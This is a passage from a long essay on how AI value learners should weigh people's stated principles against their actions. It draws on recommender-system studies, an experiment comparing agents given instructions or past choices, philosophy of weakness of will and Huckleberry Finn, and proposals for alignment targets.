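The researchers then trained recommender systems on the choices. In the first experiment, the system trained on rushed choices ranked own-group films 2.7 places higher than others, while the system trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher. In the second, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9 places, even though the men's choices had shown no clear bias. A system that predicts average behaviour smooths out individual tastes, so a faint group preference makes up more of what remains. Ranking then turns tiny differences in probability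 into whole places. A value learner could amplify a faint bias in the same way. But rushing didn't make the men's own choices more biased, so the gap between the two systems in the second experiment is hard to attribute to speed.

### Facebook posts and friend suggestions

Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook's News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, and its People You May Know feature, which ranks possible new friends. In a survey of 300 American users, people reported thinking harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to react to. If haste produces bias, the ranking of posts should show more bias than the ranking of possible friends.

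On video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each personal post among the first 60 in their feed. Interviewers noted each poster's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted equally, those from their own racial group appeared 1.19 places higher. The researchers detected no difference in friend suggestions, which they checked with 436 users, and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places.

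In India, the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims in a sample of 200 users. Own-group posts appeared 1.11 places higher. For friend suggestions, the estimated difference was about 0.2 places and not distinguishable from zero, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference of up to about 0.84 places.

The American users' ratings showed almost no preference for their own group. For 104 of them, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on, and 59.9 per cent came from the user's own group. The share was 50.5 per cent among the first ten posts Facebook showed them and 44.7 per cent among the ten they most wanted to see. If the users rated posts honestly, Facebook had learned a bias that they did not want.

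The users may have exaggerated their interest in other groups' posts to avoid looking prejudiced. However, the researchers hadn't told them that the study was about race, and none of the 50 people they asked had guessed it. Agan and colleagues add that the same motive should have made friend suggestions appear biased too. That argument is less convincing, because the researchers asked users how familiar each suggested friend was, and people have little reason to misstate that. The two features also differ in many ways besides speed, as the researchers acknowledge, and nobody outside Facebook could inspect how either one worked.

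They suggest combining what users say with what they do. A company could ask a small sample of users how much they value particular posts, learn which kinds people click on more than they value, and rank those kinds lower for everyone. If the company doubted the answers, it could compare a quick behaviour, such as pausing over a post, with a slower one, such as commenting on it. The difference would indicate how people might choose with more thought.

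### Political posts on Twitter

Ranking by what people say they want had a different effect for politics. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Twitter ranked posts by predicted engagement, which includes liking, replying and lingering. Users saw both sets in a mixed order and said, for each post, whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

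Overall, users slightly preferred Twitter's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18. The political posts that Twitter selected were much angrier, and its selection as a whole contained more hostility towards the other political side and left users feeling worse about that side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks posts by engagement. A learner that measured time would infer that users liked the ranking and would miss their preference for the most recent political posts.

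Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 posts by that user's answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the user's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the user's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

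On Facebook, people's stated preferences were less biased towards their own race or religion than the ranking was. On Twitter, however, following stated preferences favoured people's own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that this preference may be partly deliberate, in which case asking people to reflect won't remove it. The small pool of posts may also have mattered, since Twitter had chosen about half of them for engagement and the pool may have contained few civil posts from opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, the feed became much less hostile to the other side without showing users more posts from their own side.

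A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some engagement expresses disagreement. The researchers asked 715 American users about general values such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They then correlated the two sets of values, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' stated values fairly well (0.30), but the values that X's ranking promoted were slightly opposed to them (−0.15).

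The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. In both parties, the posts that people liked or reposted fitted their stated values much better than the posts they replied to. People may reply to argue, and X had given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If so, the ranking would show them more posts to argue with. This explanation is tentative because the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people, and did not test causes.

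The finding complicates the proposal to trust slower behaviour. Writing a reply takes longer than clicking "like", but replies were a worse guide to users' stated values than likes were. A value-learning system therefore has to account for the purpose of an act as well as how long it took. If Dana spends an evening arguing with posts that defend abortion, and her neighbour spends an evening arguing with posts that defend private handguns, a system that treats replies as approval will wrongly count both as supporting the posts they opposed.

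Other researchers ask users what they want before ranking their feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people choose values that matter to them and a program re-ranks their feed to match. The first experiment tests whether they can tell the re-ranked feed from the ordinary one, which is easier to establish than whether it serves them better. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imagined people. The participants' comments suggest that platforms keep ranking by engagement because it suits the business rather than because it reflects what users value.

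### Why longer visits can be worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that even a company that only wanted to make its users happy could harm them if it judged their happiness by their behaviour. They compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although she was hoping he would take it away. Refilling the bowl might have been right if it had held salad.

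In their model, a user views one item after another and has two decision-making systems. The impulsive one moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability p. Otherwise the reflective one decides. It gains an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she visits at all, her expected net value S and the expected number of items T are

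$$E[S] = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that she wants. The second covers the part after she has had enough, when only impulse keeps her there. The table gives the results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
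| Somewhat harder to stop viewing | 1/2 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very hard to stop viewing | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Worthwhile for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same average length of visit, but in one the user gains nothing and in the other she gains twice as much as she did originally. A company that observed only the length of visits could not tell the two cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only p, the setting that maximises viewing always leaves the user with a net value of zero. A company that kept increasing p would see viewing rise until it passed that setting, and then she would stop visiting altogether.

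In the model, raising p can benefit the user up to a point if items with more impulsive appeal are also more valuable to the reflective system. The company therefore needs to know how appeal and value correlate in its own content, and it may have to ask users about this.

The model treats the reflective system's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The assumption is easy to accept for videos, because the impulsive system adds only a wish to see the next one. It is harder to accept in Dana's case, because designers can disagree about whether her calm judgement should overrule the one she made under pressure.

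### Recommending what someone will choose

If ranking by clicks favors tempting items, a company might rank items by users' considered ratings instead. Anwar, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) show in *Recommendation and Temptation* that this can also fail, because recommending something worthwhile does no good if the person then chooses something else. One of them once ordered the four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later.

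Their model gives each item two scores for each person. Enrichment, u, is the value she gets from it, and temptation, v, is its immediate pull. She chooses the option with the highest λu + (1 − λ)v, where λ is the weight she gives enrichment. Her options include anything she could do away from the platform. λ is larger when she rates an item afterwards, on the assumption that people reflect more when rating than when choosing. In this invented example, λ is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings.

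| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science programme | 5 | 4 | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| Cat video | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Online gambling, off the platform | 0 | 5 | 3.75 | – |

A system that follows ratings recommends the lecture, but the user gambles instead because gambling has a higher choice score, and she gains nothing. A system that follows clicks recommends the cat video, and she gains 2. The best recommendation is the science programme, which is tempting enough to keep her from gambling and gives her 5. If her alternative were revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, it would be best to recommend none of the three, since each would draw her away from revising.

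Anwar and colleagues estimate both scores by combining ratings with clicks. In simulations, their method gave users more enrichment than systems that relied on ratings or clicks alone. They also used a large set of real film ratings, but they had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation didn't affect the ratings. The simulated users behaved according to the model, so the results show that the method works if the model is right, but not whether real people behave that way.

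The method also depends on ratings being more reflective than choices. That may well be true of a private film rating, but someone making a statement about abortion to a congregation may want approval, and the model has no term for that.

### Past choices against written instructions

AI agents that act for people raise the question more directly, because a person can either tell an agent what she wants or let it study her choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested both methods with 267 American adults. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then, while able to see those choices, wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. Later, each person made 13 similar choices. The researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a person's first 13 choices and another copy the same person's instructions, and had each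 copy predict the later choices.

| What the agent received | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Choices had a statistically significant but small advantage over instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided those choices came from the less obvious questions. Because AI-written instructions did nearly as well as the choices, Ellis and Huang conclude that the problem is mostly that people have difficulty describing their preferences. Results also varied widely between people. Choices gave better predictions for 46 per cent of people, instructions did for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest.

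When people had to choose one of the two agents to act for them, and one was more accurate, 56 per cent chose the more accurate one, which is not significantly more than half. Most chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

The researchers treated the later choices as the correct answers, which favours the agent that learned from earlier choices. If someone makes the same kind of mistake in both rounds, an agent that copies the mistake is marked right, while an agent that follows her instructions to avoid it is marked wrong. Some questions were designed to bring out a known inconsistency. A person might prefer a sure prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. Under standard theory she should not switch, because both chances have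 been cut to a quarter. Each extra reversal reduced the accuracy of the instructions by 4.1 percentage points and that of the choices by 2.6.

Those reversals could be errors or show that she values certainty in a way the theory leaves out. The experiment measures only how well each agent predicts the reversals. Ellis and Huang leave social desirability bias and present bias (giving immediate rewards too much weight) to future work. They note that a person's true preferences may be unclear in these cases, which are the ones where Dana's statement or act would mislead a learner.

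The experiment also shows that a designer's choice of language model can unintentionally settle a conflict between what people say and what they do. When an agent had both kinds of evidence and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49 per cent of the time.

### Recovering the weights of several values

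Predicting an agent's choices does not show which values produced them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to recover the weight an agent gives to each of several named values. Their method first learns what each value means in practice from comparisons of which course of action serves it better. It then searches for weights that would reproduce the agent's behaviour.

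In one simulation, artificial firefighters balanced professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (the researchers' term for saving as many lives as possible, even in dangerous conditions). For an agent with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the method recovered 0.401 and 0.601. The recovered weights predicted over 99 per cent of the agents' preferences between pairs of action sequences. In another simulation, drivers on a map of Shanghai weighed fuel use, comfort and travel time, and the method reproduced their routes almost perfectly.

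A learner would need weights like these if Dana's principle was outweighed. But the method assumes that agents act on their values, apart from some random variation. If Dana acted from weakness of will, the method would still record a low weight for her principle. The researchers also gave the method the simulated agents' complete policies, which nobody has for a real person, and they have not yet tested it on human decisions.

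It further assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means, but people disagree about what safety means when it comes to guns. Dana's neighbour thinks that privately owned handguns make people less safe, while a man down the street may think that his handgun makes his family safer. Both may care equally about safety, but a learner that applied one person's definition to both would infer that the other cares little about it.

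### Applying the results to abortion and guns

None of these tests concerns a contested moral question like the one Dana and her neighbour face. Choosing between lotteries is not morally contested. The Twitter studies deal with politics, but Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see, and someone may want to avoid posts about abortion whatever they believe about it. No participant stated a principle about abortion or guns and then had to decide whether to keep it.

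The argument about speed can still apply here, because it concerns how people choose rather than what they choose. It applies more to the neighbour's frightened purchase than to Dana's abortion. A designer who discounts hasty acts should also discount hasty survey answers. The designer would also have to discount the act of a man who favours gun rights but, shaken by a shooting, gives up his gun in an afternoon.

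The choice of what to test predictions against matters even more for moral questions than for lotteries. Suppose a company builds one assistant from people's gun purchases and another from their stated views on handguns, then tests both on who buys a gun the following year. People who once bought a gun in a moment of fear may do so again, and the assistant trained on purchases would get credit for predicting it. If the company instead tested both on next year's survey answers, the assistant trained on stated views would probably do better, partly because people repeat what their colleagues like to hear. In each case, the company would have decided what counts as a person's values when it chose the test.

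Each person could instead decide which evidence her assistant should follow. Ellis and Huang's participants were trying to pick the agent that would best match their own later choices, and they often picked the worse one. But Dana might want something else from an assistant. She could know that her past act better predicts what she will do next and still ask for help keeping to her principle.

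## Philosophical cases for trusting the act or the principle

If Dana asks an assistant to help her keep to her principle, she is treating her abortion as a lapse. A friend might instead say that the abortion showed what she really cares about, and that she should give up the principle. Philosophers have defended both responses, for reasons that have little to do with predicting what she will do next.

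### Failing a standard one holds

The simplest argument for trusting acts is that people do what they think best, so anyone who breaks a principle can't really hold it. Plato's Socrates denied that people ever act against their own better judgement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*. The argument has some force, because if a person's reasons cause her actions, one would expect her to act on the reasons she considers strongest.

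Davidson (2001), in the 1969 essay *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, agrees that reasons cause actions but denies that the most powerful cause is always the reason the person judges best. He distinguishes the conditional judgement that, given everything I know, it is better to leave the cake from the unconditional judgement that eating it is better. The unconditional judgement amounts to an intention to eat the cake. In the version given in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, a woman weighs taste against health and concludes that she should leave the cake, but then forms her intention from the taste alone. She breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which tells people to act on the judgement based on all their available reasons.

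According to Tenenbaum, many philosophers reject part of this account, and some, including Pears and Bratman, think people can act even against their unconditional judgements. On either view, the woman still believes she should have left the cake, so eating it does not show that she lacked the standard.

"Abortion is wrong" is a general principle, but Davidson is concerned with judgements about particular choices. Dana was weak-willed in his sense only if she had considered her children, her money and everything else, and concluded that she should continue this pregnancy. If she concluded that ending it was best, she followed her judgement, though she broke her principle. A learner would therefore need evidence of what she thought best that week, all things considered.

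Davidson also points out that weak will isn't always giving in to pleasure. In his example, a man lying comfortably in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them. Similarly, a woman could judge that ending her pregnancy would be best but continue it because she can't let go of a rule she learned as a child. A designer who looked for weak will only where people break moral rules would miss her case.

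*How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) defines weakness of will differently, as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat. A man who accepts every argument for giving up meat is weak-willed if he keeps vowing to stop and then giving in. If he has never intended to stop, he is inconsistent, and perhaps culpable, but Holton would not call him weak-willed. On this definition, Dana was weak-willed only if she had resolved beforehand not to have an abortion. A woman who has never imagined needing one probably has made no such resolution.

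The definition also depends on the word "unreasonable". Holton imagines resolving to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, then finding the thirst far worse than expected. It would be sensible to drink and stubborn to hold out. If Dana made her resolution at 20 and found at 30 that keeping it would be much harder than she had imagined, her conduct alone doesn't show whether she revised it reasonably. A learner that adopted Holton's definition would still need a normative assumption.

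Ordinary usage doesn't settle how to define weakness of will. Experiments reported in *What in the world is weakness of will?* suggest that people apply the term loosely, influenced by several factors, and that their usage matches neither Holton's definition nor its main rival. Yao argues in *Strong-willed Akrasia* that someone can even be strong-willed in acting against her best judgement. That description fits a woman who has an abortion against her best judgement better than the image of a woman reaching for cake does, because an abortion takes planning.

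### Desires a person does not want to act on

The best argument for listening to what people say is that people who act identically can have different attitudes toward their own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) describes three addicts who take the same drug whenever the craving comes. One hates his addiction and struggles against it every time, another has never considered whether he wants to have the craving, and a third is delighted with it. A record of their drug-taking would not show these differences.

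They differ in what Frankfurt calls second-order volitions, which are desires about which desire should move them to act. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt argues that by siding with this desire, he makes it more truly his own, so he can meaningfully say that the craving moves him against his will. If Dana says that she wanted the relief of not being pregnant but did not want that desire to decide the matter, she gives a learner information it could not get from her act.

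Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, makes a related distinction between wanting something and valuing it. In his example, a squash player who is losing badly has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player assigns no value at all to doing so, not even a small value that his other concerns outweigh. A reward function that explained his restraint by subtracting the fear of arrest from the pleasure of hitting someone would therefore describe him wrongly, even if it predicted his behavior perfectly.

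Watson also offers a way to tell the two apart. A man who chooses celibacy because he finds it more fulfilling may admit that he gives up something good. A man who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work believes he loses nothing by resisting them. A learner could ask Dana's neighbour what she would lose by selling her handgun. If she says she would lose protection, she values it, and it may have outweighed her principle. If she says she would lose only a fear she despises, the purchase looks more like an error.

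But the man who blames the devil also shows why we shouldn't always trust a person's judgement over their desires. Many people would say that the man's judgement is mistaken and his desires are harmless. Frankfurt acknowledges that people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires, form them capriciously, and base them on something other than morality, and that some people act kindly when they intend to be nasty. Lecture notes from Pomona College therefore raise the question of whether a person's second-order desires are always what she really wants.

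### What a hypocrite's conduct proves

If Dana was never sincere and professed her principle only to please her congregation, a learner should change its beliefs about Dana but not about abortion. A doctor who smokes may still be right that smoking kills. Batson's participants ignored a coin flip when they didn't like the result, and nobody concluded from this that fairness is a mistake. Even if the columnist in The Nation is right that people who call abortion murder don't believe it, abortion could still be wrong for reasons those people have failed to take seriously.

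Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, but he enslaved several hundred people during his life. A learner that relied on his actions and ignored his words would have learned the worse values.

Insincerity matters when a statement serves as testimony. If a priest says he has thought about abortion for years and concluded that it is wrong, his conclusion carries a little weight with someone who trusts his judgement, but it loses that weight if he never believed it. His insincerity doesn't weaken any argument he gave, because a listener can examine the argument without relying on him. The same applies to a politician who campaigns against private handguns but keeps one himself.

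### Huckleberry Finn's act

The most famous argument for trusting the act comes from Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. A boy called Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him, because he believes that helping Jim escape is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white.

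In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) describes Huck's failure to turn Jim in as a contest between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. Bennett notes that Huck's reasons, which concern ownership and ingratitude, all favor turning Jim in. He has only feelings against them, as when Jim calls him his best friend and Huck loses his resolve. Afterwards Huck concludes that he is too weak to do right and decides to stop bothering with morality.

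Huck blames his failure to turn Jim in on weak will. A learner that accepted this explanation would infer that he values returning escaped people to their owners, and an assistant built on that inference would help him do it next time. Frankfurt's test would not prevent this, because Huck wants to act on his desire to turn Jim in. Evidence of inner struggle would not prevent it either. Holton notes that people who hold to a resolution against temptation usually feel the effort, and that their pulse and blood pressure rise. Such signs can show that someone sincerely holds a standard, and Huck's distress shows that he sincerely believes he should turn Jim in.

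Nomy Arpaly (2003), in *Unprincipled Virtue*, thinks Bennett gives Huck too little credit by treating his sympathy as a mere feeling. She argues that Huck, after talking with Jim during the journey and hearing about his hopes and family, has come to see Jim as a person like himself, though he never puts it in those words, and that this is why he can't betray Jim. If so, Huck does the right thing for the reason that makes it right, and he deserves credit for it even though he mistakenly believes it is wrong.

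The two interpretations predict different behaviour. If only affection moved Huck, he would also protect a friend who had robbed a widow, and he would turn in a runaway he had never met. If he was responding to Jim's humanity, he should be reluctant to turn in a stranger too. Similarly, in Cowan and colleagues' interviews, Ryan says he would support his sister through an abortion but not a stranger.

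Another of Arpaly's examples doesn't depend on the reader knowing which act was right. Emily believes that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, but she becomes restless and sad and loses the will to study. Her feelings respond to real features of her situation that, given everything else she wants and believes, are good reasons to leave, though she doesn't recognise them as reasons. If she quits, she acts against her best judgement but more sensibly than if she had followed it, because her judgement left out things she cares about. A learner can look for this pattern by checking whether the act or the principle fits better with the rest of a person's life.

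Bennett is more cautious than his example suggests. He refuses to give his sympathies a "blank cheque", and he thinks that someone who rightly fought against Germany in the Second World War should not have let the horrors he saw turn him into a pacifist. Principles also help people when they feel angry or mean. Bennett thinks Huck was wrong to suppose that he had to either obey the morality he had learned or have none. Huck could have revised his principles in light of his sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did after seeing men die in a gas attack.

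### Professed motives and reputation

Huck sincerely believes in his bad principle. In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson (2018) give a different reason to distrust what people profess. They argue that people often act from selfish motives and hide this even from themselves, because people are more convincing when they believe their own flattering explanations. One of their examples is that people give more to charity when others are watching or when a friend asks, and seldom check which charity does the most good, which would be strange if they only wanted to help.

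On this view, Dana's private answers may also mislead a learner, so the learner should work out which motive best explains the details of what she does. Moon and Krems reasoned this way when they compared opponents' support for several bills that would save equal numbers of lives.

The argument also applies to acts, though, because acts have audiences too. A conspicuous donation can help a person's reputation, and so can wearing a gun or an empty holster. A person may also hold a value that she benefits from professing, as when a kind nurse enjoys being thought kind. Professing a standard wins approval only if the audience approves of the standard, so even a completely insincere statement by Dana is evidence of what her congregation values.

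Assuming that people profess principles for the sake of their reputation can also be a mistake. One critic read Huck as wavering between honesty and respectability. Bennett calls this hopelessly wrong and quotes another critic, who says that Huck scarcely cares about being respectable. A learner that made this assumption would have reached the right verdict about Jim by misunderstanding Huck.

### Whether the Finn case can guide a learner

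Readers trust Huck's act because they know before they open the novel that slavery is wrong. A learner without that knowledge sees a boy who sincerely accepts a rule and breaks it out of sympathy. Bennett also describes a mother whose sick child screams and clings to her when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she gave in to her pity and sent the doctor away, she too would be acting against her principle, but most of us would think the principle was right.

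Bennett adds the case of Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler praised his generals for carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows". Bennett believes that Himmler felt some sympathy and suffered nausea and stomach convulsions because of it, but overrode that sympathy on principle.

| Person | What trusting the act would teach | What trusting the principle would teach |
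|---|---|---|
| Huck | Protect Jim | Return Jim to slavery |
| The mother, if she gives in | Keep the doctor away | Let the doctor examine the child |
| Himmler | Commit genocide | Commit genocide |

Neither policy gives an acceptable answer in every row. Himmler's row is worse for a value learner than the other two because his words and deeds agree. A learner that lowers its confidence only when the two conflict would record his values with great confidence.

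Maxine, whom Cowan and colleagues interviewed, said that abortion is murder but drove a friend to a clinic. A supporter of abortion rights may compare her to Huck, because she helped a friend in trouble despite her community's rule. An opponent may compare her to the mother of the sick child, because she responded to the distress in front of her and forgot the unborn child, who couldn't cry out.

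A hypothetical student has always thought abortion acceptable, but after booking an appointment and seeing the scan, she can't go through with it. An opponent of abortion may think that her society, like Huck's, taught her that a certain kind of human being doesn't count, and that her sympathy was wiser than her principles. A supporter of abortion rights may think she gave up her plans because a picture on a screen stirred feelings that are little evidence of what an embryo is. Each reader decides whether she is like Huck by first deciding what the fetus is, so the comparison can't help a learner without an answer to that question.

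The same thing happens with guns. A man who thinks nobody should ever disarm a free citizen quietly removes the pistols from his depressed brother's house. A woman who thinks private citizens should not have handguns lends one to a friend whose former husband is stalking her. Both break a rule they accept because they care about someone, and people will disagree about which of them was right.

Dana may not resemble Huck at all, because his act put him at risk for someone else's sake, while hers partly served herself. The comparison is closer if she was thinking mainly of the children she already has than if she was thinking of her own exhaustion, although there is nothing shameful in acting out of exhaustion.

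Huck's case gives a learner a reason not to treat breaking a principle as weakness of will by default, even when the person describes it that way. Huck's lie also fits the care he shows Jim throughout the journey, so by the standard from Emily's case it is a good guide to what he values. The learner can't use that standard to judge whether his values are right, though, since Himmler might well have met it too.

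### From what people value to what is right

Bennett concedes that he can't prove that his own morality is better than the ones he condemns. He calls a morality bad when he deeply disapproves of its principles, and he relies on his readers to agree. A machine that had learned everything about what people approve of would be in the same position, since facts about what people want don't by themselves entail anything about what they ought to do.

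They might still be evidence. If people are at all sensitive to what matters morally, as Arpaly thinks Huck was, agreement among many of them should count for something. A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, shows how much it could count. Suppose 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. In Huck's Missouri, people learned their views on slavery from each other, so their judgements were not independent, and most of them did worse than chance on this question. A learner can't estimate how likely people are to be right about abortion without already having some idea of the answer.

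Facts are easier to check than morals, and some of what people say and do rests on factual beliefs. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats values as psychological facts and argues that a learner can infer them from each other, because people value many things only as means. I don't need to see how a stranger reacts to a scorpion in his bedroom to know that he wouldn't want one there, given that he wants to stay healthy. In his model, the total value of an outcome o is

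$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and each Impact term is how much the person believes o changes the expected value of x_i, something else she cares about.

Suppose the neighbour's principle makes owning a handgun worth −1 to her. She would lose 100 points if a burglar hurt her, and she believes that the gun reduces the chance of this from 3 to 1 per cent. The Impact term is (−100 × 0.01) − (−100 × 0.03) = 2, so the total is 1 and she buys the gun. If the gun actually makes no difference to her risk, the total with accurate beliefs is −1, and she bought it because of a false belief rather than a lack of principle. Similarly, if a man refuses to keep a gun only because he overestimates the danger to his children, correcting his belief would count against his refusal.

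De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an assistant should serve what people want or what they would want with accurate beliefs. Even if a learner aimed for the latter, evidence could correct only some beliefs. Dana's abortion might rest on a mistaken belief that nobody would help her with childcare, or her principle might rest on a mistaken belief about when an embryo can feel pain. Evidence could correct either belief. But Huck's principle rests on the belief that one person can own another, and no observation would have shown him that this was false. Nor can observation settle whether a fetus has the moral standing of a child.

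### What a machine should aim at

If preferences are poor evidence of what is right, designers have to decide whether a machine should aim at preferences at all. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible targets: a person's instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences, the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational, her interests, and moral values. These can conflict in Dana's case. She might instruct the assistant to help her avoid another abortion, show by her actions that she prefers to have one, and have an interest that neither her words nor her actions reveal, such as leaving a violent partner.

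Gabriel objects to relying on revealed preferences partly because people sometimes prefer what harms themselves or others, and because their ordinary choices give little evidence of what they would prefer in rare emergencies. He argues that because reasonable people disagree about morals, designers should look for principles that people with different views could accept as fair, rather than try to find the true morality. He considers looking for common ground such as human rights, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society, and using democratic procedures.

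These methods could help a good deal in guiding an assistant's general conduct, but they are hard to apply to abortion. Both sides appeal to human rights, so that appeal doesn't settle the dispute. Asking people to choose a rule without knowing who they will be works only if someone has already decided whether they could turn out to be the fetus. A vote would produce a rule that people may have reason to obey, but the rule could still be wrong, just as a vote in Huck's Missouri could have produced a rule upholding slavery.

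In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019) proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. He responds to the worry that such machines would learn from bad people by arguing that they would study behaviour without imitating it, as criminologists study crime without becoming criminals. His example is an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's education. The machine learns that he wants his children educated, and looks for a way to help that harms nobody.

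This reply works well for part of Dana's problem. A machine that observed her abortion could learn that she wants to keep her children fed and housed, without concluding that she wants abortions. It could then help her provide for them, whatever it made of her principle. The reply also changes the Finn case, because Russell's machine is supposed to serve everyone's preferences. Jim wants to be free, so the machine would have a reason to help him even if it had misread Huck completely.

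The same difficulty arises when the machine has to decide whose preferences count. Jim's do, but Missouri law denied this, and a machine couldn't have learned that they count from the behaviour of the people who enforced that law. People also disagree about whether a fetus counts before it has any preferences to observe. Russell accepts, too, that machines may need to treat people differently if they want others to suffer. Giving such desires no weight seems right, but it is a moral judgement that somebody adds to the data.

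Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that preferences leave out the content of people's values, that some values may not fit on a single scale, and that people construct many of their preferences from their values when they need them. They propose aligning each system with standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, develops this idea using hospitals as an example. Nurses may emphasise care of the whole patient while doctors emphasise accurate diagnosis, and a system that averaged their preferences would lose this difference. Li suggests treating AI systems more like tools built for a particular purpose, which aren't meant to suit every setting.

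A defender of preferences can answer that the negotiators will bring their preferences to the negotiation, and that a richer account of preferences could include the reasons behind them. De Font-Reaulx agrees that a single utility number hides why people want things, but his remedy is a better model of what people value. Li also reports work by Edelman and colleagues (2025), who want models of values to include a justification, so that a machine can tell a value from a product of addiction or manipulation. For Dana, this would mean recording why she thinks abortion is wrong as well as that she thinks so. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a good justification.

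Standards for roles seem more promising where people can agree on the role despite disagreeing about abortion or guns. Opponents and supporters of abortion rights might both accept that a general assistant should answer medical questions accurately, keep Dana's history private and avoid steering her. They would agree less about an assistant that a hospital uses to refer patients. Li warns that negotiation is unfair in its own way, because it leaves the communities concerned to articulate their values, and some have far fewer resources for this than others. If a clinic's patients have no time to attend the meetings, the standard will mostly reflect the views of those who attend.

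## Studies that ask people to reconcile words and deeds

People can negotiate a standard for an assistant only if they can say what they value, and Dana's words and deeds suggest different answers. A learner could point out the conflict to her and record what she endorses after thinking about it. She might call the abortion a mistake, give up the principle, or keep the principle and explain why her case was different. Her considered answer would be a third kind of evidence, because neither her original statement nor her act was a response to the conflict. But that answer is still part of her policy, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. The learner has to assume that considered answers are a better guide to her values than earlier ones.

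### From slogans to considerations

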